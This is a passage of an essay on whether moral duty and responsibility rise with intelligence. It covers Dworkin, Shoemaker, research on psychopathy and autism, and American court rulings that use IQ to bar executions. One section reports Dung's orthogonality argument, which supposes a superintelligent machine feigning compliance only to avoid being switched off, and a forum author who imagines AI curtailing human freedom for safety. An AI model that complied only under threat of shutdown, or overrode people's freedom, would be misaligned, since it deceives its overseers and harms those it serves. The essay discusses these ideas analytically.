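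In 1979 Daniel Wikler, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, raised a difficulty about relying on a minimum level of intelligence. Societies restrict the freedom of some adults with intellectual disabilities, for example in handling money, and say this is for their own protection. If being more intelligent justifies this, much more intelligent beings could restrict the freedom of ordinary adults on the same ground. A minimum seems to prevent that, because ordinary adults are intelligent enough to run their own lives and any further intelligence isn't needed for that. But a society helps to decide who falls below the minimum, because it decides how complicated life is.

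Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes a later chapter in which Wikler develops the point. People with mild intellectual disabilities may manage well on certain farms but become incompetent when they move to a city, because the majority has arranged the city to suit itself. If some people enhanced their intelligence and others did not, the enhanced might rearrange society until everyone else was incompetent. Wikler concludes that they would then be within their rights to take away other people's rights, presumably for humanitarian reasons. Hanson asks whether people who think their superior minds entitle them to rule others would accept being ruled by others with superior minds, and one reader answered no.

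Miller's list suggests a better answer than Wikler's. If the enhanced made the city unmanageable, they caused ordinary people's incompetence and probably benefited from the change. For both reasons, they have a duty to try to make the city simpler before they take over anyone's affairs. They might have to give up a good deal to do this, though there could be a limit to how much they owe. An adult can be incompetent in one matter and competent in another, so a person who can't cope with the city's mortgages still has a duty to tell the truth. Ordinary people might lose control over their money in the new city, but they wouldn't fall below Rawls's minimum.

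### The slavery of the talented

If duties grow with ability, gifted people may end up with less freedom than others. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called this problem "the slavery of the talented" in 1981. In asking how a society could divide its resources equally, he considered treating people's talents as resources for everyone to share. He rejected the idea because gifted people would have to work at whatever paid best to buy back their own time.

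Suppose everyone must hand over half of what they could earn in 2,000 hours of work a year. A surgeon who could earn £150 an hour owes £150,000, and a gardener who could earn £15 an hour owes £15,000. Each can pay by working 1,000 hours in their own trade. But if the surgeon would rather be a gardener, she would have to garden for 10,000 hours to pay what she owes. A year has only 8,760 hours, so her greater earning ability prevents her from choosing a way of life that is open to him.

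One reply is to tax what people earn rather than what they could earn. If the surgeon gardens for 2,000 hours, she makes £30,000 and owes £15,000, the same as a gardener who works those hours. Dworkin's own solution was to ask how much insurance against low earnings people would buy if they did not know how much their talents would earn. He expected them to avoid policies so expensive that they might have to take their best-paid job to pay the premiums.

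This works for money but not for every duty. A patient may need this surgeon to operate, and a cheque from her would not help him. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that morality allows people to give some extra weight to their own projects. If so, the surgeon might have to come in for emergencies but could spend the rest of the week gardening. Even when someone has an obligation, others don't always have the right to enforce it. For example, a man may owe his sister a visit, but nobody may force him to go.

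Singer would probably accept more of the burden, since he doesn't think people's reluctance to face a conclusion counts against it. But Dworkin's worry is a good reason to reject duties that are both unlimited and enforceable. It applies to every talent, since an unlimited duty to rescue people could require a strong swimmer to stay at the beach all summer.

A limit on sacrifice also means that more capable agents must achieve more without necessarily giving up more. If nobody has to give more than a tenth of their working time, the surgeon and the gardener owe the same number of hours, though the surgeon's may save more lives. Miller reaches a similar result for climate change, where he wants all but the poorest societies to bear an equal cost per head.

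### Having a duty and acting on it

Some people hope that a very intelligent agent would do what it ought to, because it would understand morality so well. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, argues that it might not. He agrees that intelligence and moral reasoning seem connected. As evidence, he cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and adds that most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria.

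This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scholars from German universities from 1933, so many of those who left had little choice. Dung mentions the physicist Werner Heisenberg as an exception, but Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were worse because they were enthusiastic Nazis.

Dung's main argument doesn't depend on these cases. He defends the orthogonality thesis, the view that intelligence and final goals are independent. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Suppose a football player's final goal is for his team to win. If he came to want something else, he might join the other side and make his own team less likely to win. Judged by his present goal, changing it would be a mistake. Likewise, a superintelligent machine with a harmful final goal could know that the goal was wrong and be able to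 reconsider it, but not care about any reason to change it.

Dung says this holds in most situations, so there may be exceptions. For example, a machine might change its behaviour if people would otherwise switch it off, but it would be complying out of prudence and might stop once the threat had gone. He also rejects the argument that objective moral facts exist and that anyone who recognises them must be motivated to act on them. He describes most of his case as a defence against objections, with only tentative positive reasons for expecting the thesis to hold for machines built by methods like today's. The thesis implies that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, not that intelligent machines will have bad ones.

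The forum post *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* questions the economist Scott Sumner's view that agents become more ethical as they become more intelligent. Its author gives a probability of over 90 per cent that agents who cooperate with one another will dominate the world, but is much less sure that they will cooperate with humans. Children have lost much of their freedom to wander in recent decades, as if their caretakers valued safety above happiness, and the author can easily imagine AI treating humans the same way.

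The author's other example is factory farming. Most people seem to know the ethical objections to how farms keep chickens, but their behaviour appears to depend mainly on cost. The author's impression is that rising intelligence has not improved the treatment of animals, while rising wealth has improved it slightly. This impression is not based on data, but it fits Dung's argument. By the reasoning Sen takes from the Buddha, people have duties to chickens because they have so much power over them, but many shoppers who would agree still buy the cheapest eggs.

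## Can an agent be responsible in one respect and not in another?

Philosophers who study blame often treat seeing a reason and acting on it as separate abilities. Some shoppers, for example, accept the case against factory farming but still buy the cheapest eggs. They see a reason to spend more and don't act on it. Other people don't see the reason but would act on it if they did. Whether we may fairly blame either group is a different question from what they ought to do.

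### Seeing reasons and acting on them

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call these abilities receptivity and reactivity to reasons. They hold that a person is responsible for an action only if it came from a way of deciding that has enough of both. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) extends their account.

Receptivity must follow an understandable pattern and include some moral reasons. Suppose Eric thinks a price of $1,000 is a reason not to buy a Super Bowl ticket, but sees nothing against paying $1,001 or $5,000. He has recognized one good reason, but he can't understand why it is one. Reactivity requires less. The person, deciding in the same way, need only have acted on a good reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation.

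The standards differ because people often do wrong knowingly. If responsibility required acting on every good reason, a thief who knew he shouldn't steal but did so anyway could not be blamed. But *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains why responding to a single reason is not enough. A shoplifter might resemble Eric, and refrain if the fine were exactly £1,000 but not if it were any larger. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns, and they require regular receptivity to exclude it.

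Someone can have plenty of receptivity and very little reactivity. In Coates and Swenson's main example, Marcia promises to meet you at the airport but doesn't come. She knows she ought to, but she is depressed and can't get herself off the couch. They also quote the writer Andrew Solomon, who lay in bed crying during his own depression because he could not make himself take a shower. This seemed "idiotic" to him, so he evidently saw a reason to wash. Marcia still meets Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for reactivity, because she would presumably have got up if her flat had been on fire.

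*Precis for Responsibility from the Margins* (Shoemaker, 2018) describes the reverse case of autistic people who decide well once they have all the facts, but who have trouble recognising some of them, especially those that depend on reading other people. They would act on these facts if somebody pointed them out.

### Three kinds of responsibility

In 1962 the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that treating people as responsible means being ready to respond to them with feelings such as resentment and gratitude. When someone seems incapable of ordinary relationships, we put these feelings aside and think about how to manage or treat the person. Shoemaker objects that this divides people too sharply into those who are responsible and those who aren't. A man with advanced dementia may be unable to make sensible decisions about his future but still be kind, and it seems right to admire him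 for his kindness.

In *Responsibility From the Margins*, Shoemaker therefore divides responsibility into three kinds. Coates and Swenson describe a second friend, Thomas, who can illustrate them. Thomas also leaves you at the airport, but only because one of his favourite films is on television.

You might think less of Thomas as a person because he is selfish. This is a judgement of his character, and it makes sense only if what he did reflects what he cares about or is committed to. Shoemaker calls this kind of responsibility attributability, and the feelings that go with it are admiration and disdain. Attributability requires stable cares or commitments, which small children may not yet have.

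You might also think Thomas made a bad decision, and ask him why he stayed at home instead of coming. Answerability is being open to that question. It requires the ability to compare reasons, because someone who sees no reason for the other choice can't explain why he rejected it. The feelings associated with answerability are regret and pride in the person who decided, and disapproval or approval in others.

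Finally, you might be angry that Thomas took you so lightly. In Shoemaker's view, by being angry you are asking him to acknowledge what he has done to you, so such anger is pointless toward someone who could never do so. Shoemaker calls this third kind of responsibility accountability. It requires empathy, both understanding another person's point of view and feeling something of what they feel.

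Of the three kinds of responsibility, answerability depends most on reasoning, so we might expect it to rise with intelligence. But Shoemaker holds that none of the three requires any of the others. He argues that many adults with mild intellectual disabilities are poor at weighing reasons but capable of empathy. If such a man hurts his sister's feelings, it may be unfair to criticise his judgement, but she can fairly be angry and want him to feel what he has done. A psychopath may be able to weigh some reasons but not to take another person's feelings seriously. It is then fitting to disdain him for his cruelty, but not to be angry with him in the hope that he will acknowledge what he has done.

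The details are less settled than this suggests. In a review with the same title as Shoemaker's book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, Talbert (2016) interprets him as saying that psychopaths are hardly answerable, because they can't see other people's interests as reasons. In his own summary two years later, Shoemaker says they can make certain evaluative judgements and so may be answerable. He has also changed his mind about autism.

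| Group | Attributable? | Answerable? | Accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many adults with mild intellectual disabilities | Yes | Impaired | Yes |
| Psychopaths | Yes | Yes (Shoemaker, 2018); hardly (Talbert on the book) | No |
| People with "high-functioning" autism | Yes | Yes | No (Shoemaker, 2018); yes (Shoemaker, 2022) |

Washing his hands fifty times a day because of a compulsion may reveal nothing about a person's character. But someone with scrupulosity, an obsessive worry about doing wrong, may fully endorse the worry, and then their behaviour does reflect what they care about.

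Talbert doubts that angry people always want acknowledgement. People are angry at the dead, who can't acknowledge anything, and at committed torturers and Mafiosi, who almost certainly won't. Shoemaker might reply that the Mafioso has a dormant capacity for empathy, but we would probably be angry even if we were sure he would never use it. If Talbert is right, a kind of anger can be a fitting response to psychopaths too, simply because an intelligent being has treated someone with unjustifiable cruelty. That anger would still differ from a hope that the psychopath will understand.

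### What psychopaths know

Philosophers often cite psychopaths as people who reason well but don't understand morality. Psychopathy is a set of traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Psychopaths lack receptivity if they don't know right from wrong, but have some other problem if they know and don't care.

The psychologist James Blair tested this in 1995 using a distinction most children learn early, between moral and conventional transgressions. Hitting someone is a moral transgression, and most children say it would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Talking in class is a conventional transgression, wrong only while there is a rule against it. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, Blair found that psychiatric patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder struggled to tell the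 two apart. They tended to say that breaking a convention would be wrong even if the authorities allowed it, perhaps to look good. The study included only ten psychopaths and ten controls.

Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, repeated the test with 109 prisoners. To make it harder to impress the researchers, they told the prisoners that half the acts were moral transgressions and half were conventional ones, then asked them to sort the acts. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted them.

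*Psychopaths and blame* objects that telling the prisoners how many acts belonged in each group made the task easier. It also reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variance in the answers. A clever prisoner can learn how other people use the word "moral" and sort the acts accordingly, whether or not the acts matter to him. Prisoners with the strongest emotional features of psychopathy, such as a lack of empathy or remorse, did somewhat worse. The test therefore seems to measure intelligence as much as moral understanding, and a good result is weak evidence that someone sees moral reasons as reasons.

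The largest body of evidence uses other tests. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 27 samples totaling 4,376 people. Some participants answered dilemmas about killing one person to save several. Others ranked reasons for and against an action, such as stealing a drug to save a dying wife, and scored higher if they favored reasons based on general principles over those based on self-interest.

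| Samples | Correlation of psychopathy with atypical moral judgement |
|---|---|
| All 27 samples | 0.14 |
| Dilemmas about killing to save others | 0.16 |
| Ranking of moral reasons | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Published studies only | 0.18 |
| Unpublished studies only | 0.03 (could be chance) |

A correlation of 0.14 accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. If the scores follow bell curves, someone with above-average psychopathy has about a 54 per cent chance of making more unusual moral judgements than average, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. Even this may be an overestimate, because the unpublished studies found little association.

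But the meta-analysis doesn't show that severe psychopaths judge normally. Most participants were students or members of the public who had filled in questionnaires, and fewer than a tenth came from forensic or psychiatric samples. Marshall and colleagues also counted willingness to kill one person to save several as atypical, though many moral philosophers think killing the one is correct. The results also varied widely between studies.

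A smaller set of studies asked people which concerns matter when they judge an action. The correlation between psychopathy and concern about harm was −0.26, stronger than the overall link with moral judgement. Another team found that psychopathic offenders answered dilemmas much as healthy people did, and proposed that psychopaths understand morality but don't care to act on it. Marshall and colleagues take this view seriously. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an American study in which some participants said what they personally found acceptable and others said what society would accept. Differences in personal standards and in knowledge of society's standards both seemed to play a role.

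The gaps may also cover only part of moral understanding. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, people with high and low psychopathy scores agreed about physically harming someone to achieve a goal, but the high scorers judged a threat of injury to be no worse than a neutral act. They seemed not to grasp that fear is bad in itself. Similarly, *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* reports that psychopaths perform normally on tests of working out what others think, unless the task involves emotions. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues that receptivity must therefore consist of at least two systems, and that reactivity probably does too.

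### Kennett's argument from autism

Psychologists usually explain psychopaths' behaviour by their lack of empathy. Kennett, in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, points out that psychologists have also said autistic people lack empathy, yet autistic people don't seem to share the psychopath's indifference to morality. Many are conscientious, even if they sometimes misjudge a situation. If both groups lack empathy and only one is amoral, a lack of empathy can't be the whole explanation. Kennett concludes that the core moral motive is respect for reasons, or a sense of duty. This view is closer to Kant's than to that of David Hume, who based morality on feeling.

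Kennett's view also fits the fact that extreme psychopaths neglect their own interests almost as badly as other people's, since someone who doesn't respect reasons would neglect both. Shoemaker's rival explanation is that psychopaths lack empathy for themselves, including their future selves.

One reply to Kennett is that "lack of empathy" means different things in the two groups. Psychopaths can often work out what others are thinking but respond weakly to their distress. Autistic people may find it hard to tell that someone is upset but care a great deal once they know. If so, autism doesn't show that morality can do without fellow feeling, because autistic people still have it. The philosopher Victoria McGeer replies instead that autistic people's concern for rules may come from a strong emotional need for order. Duty would then rest on a feeling, though not on empathy. Both replies are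 consistent with part of Kennett's argument, that a person can be a good moral agent while being poor at reading people, which is a large part of social skill.

*Compassionate and cognitively diverse*, a recent defence of Kant, also supports her. It considers a friend who visits you in hospital because it is right and admits to not feeling like it. Most of us would prefer a friend who wanted to come, but the paper argues that such feelings are not strictly necessary for virtue as Kant understood it. It concludes that some neurodiverse people whom Aristotle's account would exclude can be virtuous.

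Other writers object to how this literature describes autistic people. *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) says it is far from clear that autistic people lack moral empathy, and points out that non-autistic people are often bad at empathising with them. If poor empathy reduces someone's moral agency, non-autistic people have reduced agency in their dealings with autistic people. The objection is good because it suggests that empathy depends partly on how alike two people are, and so isn't a fixed ability that one of them has more of. *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) attacks the underlying assumption that neurotypical adults are the only fully responsible people, or the standard for everyone else.

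Shoemaker (2022), in *Disordered, Disabled, Disregarded, Dismissed*, accepts much of this criticism. He cites an open letter to parents in which the autistic writer Jim Sinclair says that a child who doesn't respond as expected may be perfectly able to relate to others but not share his parents' system of signals. Shoemaker now thinks that autistic people are already accountable, sometimes in non-standard ways, and that exempting them is a mistake. Exemption is also harmful, since people who are never blamed are often denied friendship and respect as well. He still exempts extreme psychopaths, to whom another person's pain is just an uninteresting fact.

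He has also changed his test of accountability. To pass, a person must now have a deep enough "moral identity", meaning an idea of the kind of person they want to be, and be able to act on it. He suggests in passing that someone incapable of emotional relationships might still pass, and offers Data, the android in *Star Trek*, as a possible example. By this test, an AI system's good answers to moral questions would be little more informative than the prisoners' sorting was. The system would still have to show that it had values of its own and acted on them.

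### Degrees of one competence?

A defender of a single axis can accept all these cases and say that they differ only in degree. On this view, empathy is how we notice reasons that come from other people's interests, and judgement is how we weigh reasons once we notice them. Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility would then all measure how well a person responds to reasons. Smith's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2012) defends a unified account against Shoemaker on somewhat similar lines, treating answerability as the basic idea.

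Coates and Swenson give the most exact account of degrees of responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as a threshold, rather like Rawls's range property, and let only blameworthiness vary above it, but Coates and Swenson think responsibility itself varies. They measure how reactive someone is by how different things would have to be for the person, deciding in the same way, to act on a good reason to do otherwise. Thomas would have done so if the film had been slightly duller, while Marcia would have needed a fire or a call offering her a million dollars, so she is less reactive than Thomas and less to blame.

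Only differences in what actually leads to an action affect how responsible the agent is for it. Suppose two murderers decide in exactly the same way, but a neuroscientist is secretly ready to make the first one go through with it and never needs to intervene. The first murderer would have been far harder to stop, but both are equally to blame.

Receptivity comes in degrees too. Alexandra, aged 14, and Davis, aged 37, each rob a shop, and neither would have done so if they had noticed a security camera. They are equally reactive, but Alexandra has had less time to learn why robbery matters to the people it hurts, so she is less responsible. Coates and Swenson attribute the difference to development and experience, but a bright girl of 14 might well score higher than Davis on a cognitive test.

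This account is convincing for comparing people who differ in one ability, but less helpful when they differ in two. Suppose we could score Marcia at 0.9 for receptivity and 0.3 for reactivity, and Alexandra at 0.5 and 0.6. If we average the scores, Marcia is more responsible, with 0.60 to Alexandra's 0.55. If we multiply them, Alexandra is more responsible, with 0.30 to Marcia's 0.27. Coates and Swenson don't say how to combine the scores, and it is hard to see what would make one method correct.

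Receptivity also varies by subject. In another of their examples, Tara is very sensitive to reasons for choosing one wine over another, while Jared misses reasons of etiquette because nobody taught him manners. Receptivity can be just as uneven within morality, as when a person sees what is wrong with a punch but not with a threat. We can call all of this one competence, but doing so won't help us decide whether to trust someone with a frightened child.

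The best evidence against a single ranking would be two groups who each have a kind of responsibility that the other lacks. Shoemaker's 2018 summary provides such a pair, describing many adults with mild intellectual disabilities as accountable but not answerable, and psychopaths as answerable but not accountable. But whether psychopaths are answerable is disputed. If they are hardly answerable, and autistic people are accountable after all, then the three groups can be ranked, with autistic people having all three kinds of responsibility, adults with mild intellectual disabilities two, and psychopaths at most one.

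A defender of a single axis could welcome that order, which puts the psychopath last, but the axis could not be intelligence. Adults with mild intellectual disabilities have low IQs by definition, and many psychopaths have average or high ones.

An agent's responsibility depends on its history as well as its present abilities. Coates and Swenson consider a racist who can barely see any reason to treat people equally. If he dulled his own moral sense through years of choosing hateful thoughts, they don't think he is much less responsible for what he does now. They think he is somewhat less responsible, though still to blame, if he merely grew up in a society that taught him nothing better. He could have the same abilities today in either case, so neither a single measure of ability nor several would explain the difference.

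A violent childhood can have a similar effect. Shoemaker discusses Robert Alton Harris, who murdered two teenagers and then calmly ate the fast food they had bought. Other prisoners on death row despised him. The philosopher Gary Watson suggests that once we learn Harris was repeatedly beaten and sexually assaulted as a child, we feel sympathy for the boy he was while still being outraged by what he did as a man. Watson is unsettled by the thought that the same childhood might have made him just as vile. Shoemaker thinks both feelings are appropriate, because in sympathising we recognise Harris as a fellow human being, and our weaker outrage reflects how damaged his moral identity was.

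## What happened when courts used an IQ score to decide culpability?

Watson could feel both outrage and sympathy towards Harris, but a court deciding whether a state may execute someone has to say yes or no. American courts have had to base that answer partly on IQ since *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), in which the U.S. Supreme Court barred states from executing people with an intellectual disability. The cases that followed show how a rule based on a single measure works in practice, although they concern blame and punishment rather than obligation.

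### Less blame for the same crime

In August 1996, Daryl Atkins and William Jones abducted and robbed an American airman, Eric Nesbitt, and drove him to an isolated place, where one of them shot him eight times. Each man accused the other, and the jury believed Jones. A psychologist for the defence measured Atkins's IQ at 59, and only about three people in a thousand score lower. The state's expert thought Atkins was of "average intelligence, at least", but had not given him an intelligence test. The jury sentenced Atkins to death.

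The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that executing people with an intellectual disability is "cruel and unusual" punishment, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. It relied partly on the growing number of states that had banned the practice and partly on its own view of culpability. People with an intellectual disability are by definition less able to process information, communicate, learn from mistakes, reason logically, control their impulses and understand how others react. The Court had already held that an average murderer is not culpable enough to deserve death, so it concluded that someone less culpable could not deserve it. It also doubted that the threat of execution would deter people who have trouble weighing consequences, and it worried about mistakes, because such defendants may confess to crimes they did not commit, give their lawyers little help and appear to feel no remorse.

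None of these reasons weakens the duty not to kill, which Atkins owed Nesbitt as much as anyone else did. The Court accepted that people with an intellectual disability often know right from wrong, and said that those who meet the usual requirements for criminal responsibility should be tried and punished. By the Court's reasoning, low intelligence can reduce the punishment someone deserves for breaking a duty without changing the duty. Judges are not authorities on moral philosophy, but their reasoning fits the view that understanding mostly affects blame.

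*Atkins* also sets only a minimum. A murderer with an IQ of 140 is no more eligible for execution than one with an IQ of 100. Rawls's range properties work the same way. The cases can therefore show how well a score identifies people below some level of culpability, but they are not evidence that culpability or obligation keeps rising with intelligence above that level.

### A score of 72

The Court left each state to define intellectual disability. The medical definitions it cited require intellectual functioning well below average, serious difficulty with everyday skills, and onset before age 18. States commonly set the first requirement at an IQ of about 70, which is two standard deviations below the mean.

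Florida treated an IQ score of 70 as a strict cutoff for intellectual disability. Freddie Lee Hall had seven admissible scores between 71 and 80, so the state's courts would not consider any other evidence that he was disabled. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that clinicians had testified that his levels of understanding were typical of toddlers. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Court rejected Florida's rule 5–4. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number" (quoted in PsychiatryOnline).

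The ruling depended partly on measurement error. Suppose someone scores 72 on a test with a standard error of 2.5 points. If he could take many equivalent tests without getting tired or learning from them, his scores would form a bell curve around their average, which psychologists call his true score. About 95 per cent of them would fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 4.9 points, of that average. The 95 per cent interval around his actual score therefore runs from about 67 to 77 and includes the cutoff. Florida's rule would allow the state to execute him, even though he might have scored 69, below the cutoff, on another day.

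The interval can make the question look more evenly balanced than it is. If we know only that a prisoner scored 72, the chance that his true score is 70 or below is about 21 per cent. It falls to about 13 per cent if he comes from the general population, because many more people have true scores in the mid-70s than in the high 60s. A prisoner usually has to prove that he is more likely than not to be intellectually disabled, and a single score of 72 can't prove that. But a 13 per cent chance of being wrong is high when the result is an execution, and *Hall* requires courts to let such a prisoner offer other evidence.

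Raising the IQ cutoff from 70 to 75 would double the number of people who fall under it, to about 4.8 per cent of the population. After *Hall*, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities insisted in *US Supreme Court Decision in Hall v. Florida* (2014) that no state may use a definition that protects only some defendants with intellectual disability. The principle is correct, but a state still needs some way to tell who has the disability.

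### The skills of daily life

The other evidence is mostly about adaptive functioning, meaning how well someone copes with everyday life. Clinicians divide it into three domains. Conceptual skills include reading and handling numbers, time and money. Social skills include making friends, judging other people's intentions and not being easily led. Practical skills include looking after oneself, shopping and holding a job.

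Bobby James Moore, who shot a shop assistant during a robbery in Texas in 1980, had serious difficulties in all three. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Moore v. Texas* (2017), at 13 he did not understand the days of the week or that subtraction is the reverse of addition. He failed every subject in the ninth grade and dropped out. After his family threw him out, he ate from rubbish bins, and kept doing so after getting food poisoning twice. A Texas judge found that he was disabled, relying on six IQ scores averaging 70.66.

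The state's highest criminal court disagreed. It accepted only two of his scores, 74 and 78, and disregarded the lower part of their error ranges. It weighed his strengths against his weaknesses, pointing out that he had survived on the streets, mowed lawns and played pool for money. It also used seven questions of its own that had no medical source, including whether the people who knew him as a child had thought he was disabled and whether he could lie effectively.

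The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reasoning by five votes to three. The error range for the score of 74 went down to 69, so the Texas court had to take his adaptive functioning seriously. Clinicians focus on what a person can't do and are wary of relying on skills he develops in prison, where other people organise his day. They count adaptive functioning as seriously impaired if it is at least two standard deviations below average in any one of the three domains. Someone who is average in conceptual and practical skills but 2.4 standard deviations below average in social skills would qualify, even though his mean across the three domains is only 0.8 below average. The Texas court instead let strengths in one area offset weaknesses in another, as an average does.

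One of the questions the Texas court used to decide whether Moore had a disability was whether his crime had required planning. Planning clearly affects how much someone is to blame, but a single crime is weak evidence of whether they have a disability. The case returned to the Supreme Court in 2019. According to Justia's *Moore v. Texas* (2019), a summary of the second ruling, the Texas court had largely repeated its earlier analysis. This time the justices themselves found that Moore had an intellectual disability.

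The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has also stopped using IQ to grade the severity of intellectual disability. It used to classify a disability as "mild" if the person's IQ was between 50 or 55 and about 70. The fifth edition, published in 2013, grades severity by adaptive functioning, because that determines how much support a person needs and because IQ scores are less valid at the bottom of the range. Of two people with an IQ of 60, one may hold a job and live alone while the other needs daily help with meals and money. Intelligence tests are still part of the diagnosis.

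### Joseph Smith's five tests

In 1997 Joseph Clifton Smith and a friend beat Durk Van Dam to death in Alabama during a robbery. Smith had taken two IQ tests by then and took three more afterwards. The years in this table come from WHEE's *Supreme Court narrowly spares 'intellectually disabled' murderer from execution*, and the error ranges come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026).

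| Year | Score | Reported error range |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 75 | none given |
| 1982 | 74 | none given |
| 1998 | 72 | 69 to 75 |
| 2014 | 78 | 72 to 83 |
| 2017 | 74 | 70 to 79 |

The ranges are not quite comparable, because the 1998 range extends one standard error each way, a 68 per cent interval, while the later two are 95 per cent intervals. A 95 per cent interval for the 1998 score would be about 66 to 78.

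A federal trial judge called it a "close case" and turned to other evidence. Smith's school had classified him as intellectually disabled in the seventh grade, and he had never kept a bank account and had trouble buying groceries. But his own expert's test put his reading at an eleventh-grade level, which the expert admitted did not fit the diagnosis. The judge found that Smith was intellectually disabled, and an appeals court agreed. Alabama appealed to the Supreme Court, which agreed to decide whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several IQ scores. JURIST's *Hamm v. Smith* (2025) describes the two hours of argument that December.

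On 21 May 2026 the Court dismissed the case, saying in a single sentence that it should not have agreed to hear it. The decision in Smith's favour stands, so he will stay in prison for life. The question about several scores remains open, so lower courts have no new rule to follow. According to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*, five justices voted to dismiss, with Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joining the three liberals. Steve Vladeck, a law professor quoted in Fritze (2026), *Divided Supreme Court decision bars Alabama from executing an inmate*, thought that Kavanaugh and Barrett were willing to side with Smith but did not want to join the liberals' reasoning.

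Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, defended the trial judge's decision to consider all the scores alongside the other evidence. She noted that none of the experts, including Alabama's own, had combined the scores into one figure, and that both sides agreed there was no single correct formula. Alabama suggested several, and the table shows roughly what they would give for Smith, along with the rule the appeals court first seemed to apply.

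| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Overlap of the three reported ranges | 72 to 75 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.8 | about 72 |
| Bottom of the range for the lowest score | 69 |

A composite of several low scores is lower than their average because doing badly on five imperfectly correlated tests is rarer than doing badly on one. If Smith's tests had a correlation of only 0.6 with one another, his composite would be about 69, below every score he got. Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the main dissent in *Hamm v. Smith*, put the composite first among the methods he considered sound, although it would help Smith more than the median would. Sotomayor quoted the disability association as saying that the true score may be lower than a cluster of low scores suggests. That can be right for the reason given above, but the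 association attributed it to regression to the mean, which by itself would raise the estimate towards 100.

Alito's best argument was against a rule that uses the bottom of the error range around the lowest score. He imagined a pupil who takes a test every year for twelve years, scores 90 or more in ten of them and in the 80s once, and gets a single 71. No sensible person would conclude that this pupil might be disabled, yet the rule would prevent a court from rejecting the claim on the scores alone. Each additional test also makes the rule easier to satisfy. Suppose someone's true score is 78 and the standard error is 2.5. A score of 75 or less is low enough for the error range to reach 70. The chance of scoring that low is about 12 per cent on one test, but about 46 per cent on at least one of five.

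Using only the highest score errs in the opposite direction. Someone with a true score of 68 has about a 70 per cent chance of scoring above 70 at least once in five tries. Lucky guesses, practice and outdated norms can all raise a score, just as anxiety, lack of sleep and lack of effort can lower one. Alito overstated his case when he argued that higher scores are more trustworthy because only the second kind of error occurs.

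### Would a number be fairer?

The main argument for a numerical rule is that it treats everyone alike. Alito warned in *Hamm v. Smith* that without one, these cases become "battles of experts", and both lower courts had admitted that Smith's fate largely depended on which expert the judge believed. It is also hard to fake a high score, so one is good evidence that a prisoner is not disabled. Smith took his first two tests as a schoolboy, long before he had any reason to fail them. The evidence about his daily life, by contrast, came partly from relatives, who may have wanted to save him.

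An IQ score can also protect prisoners. Atkins's score of 59 was better evidence than the impression of an expert who had not tested his intelligence. A firm rule based on scores might have saved Jerome Bowden. In 1986 a psychologist chosen by Georgia measured his IQ at 65, but the parole board decided that he understood his crime and his punishment, and the state executed him the next day.

Applying the same cutoff to everyone can still produce different results for people with the same ability. If two prisoners with a true score of exactly 70 each take one test, there is an even chance that they end up on different sides of a cutoff of 70. Tests of adaptive functioning have errors too, so measurement error isn't a reason to use several measures instead of one. The better argument against relying on IQ alone is that people with the same score can differ greatly in what they understand and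 manage.

It is also unclear how unequal the present system is. Smith's lawyers counted 43 cases since *Hall* in which courts had weighed several scores, and Alito counted 56 by including some in which they may not have. Neither count shows how often claims succeed in each state. The rules have certainly differed, and before 2017 Texas used different standards for the death penalty than for other purposes. Smith will live, although the experts in his case disagreed. A month after dismissing his case, the Supreme Court declined, without ruling on the merits, to hear that of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner. Totenberg (2026), in *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*, reports that Saldaño is likely to be executed even though experts for both sides had found him ineligible.

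Alito also objected that adaptive functioning has little to do with blame. Whether a man cooked his own food matters less to what he deserves for a murder than whether he could control his impulses or understand the consequences. This is a good objection, but it also applies to IQ, since intelligence tests don't measure impulse control or the understanding of other people's reactions. Weaknesses in both were among the reasons the Court gave in *Atkins*. Before 2002 juries could consider such abilities directly, but Atkins's lawyers argued that juries could not reliably tell who was less culpable.

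Justice Clarence Thomas would overrule *Atkins* and return to something like the older system. He thinks the decision degrades people with mild disabilities by treating them as if they could not have known better. Shoemaker has a similar worry about exempting people from blame. But in *Atkins* the Court held only that people with intellectual disabilities are not blameworthy enough to be executed, so they can still be blamed and imprisoned.

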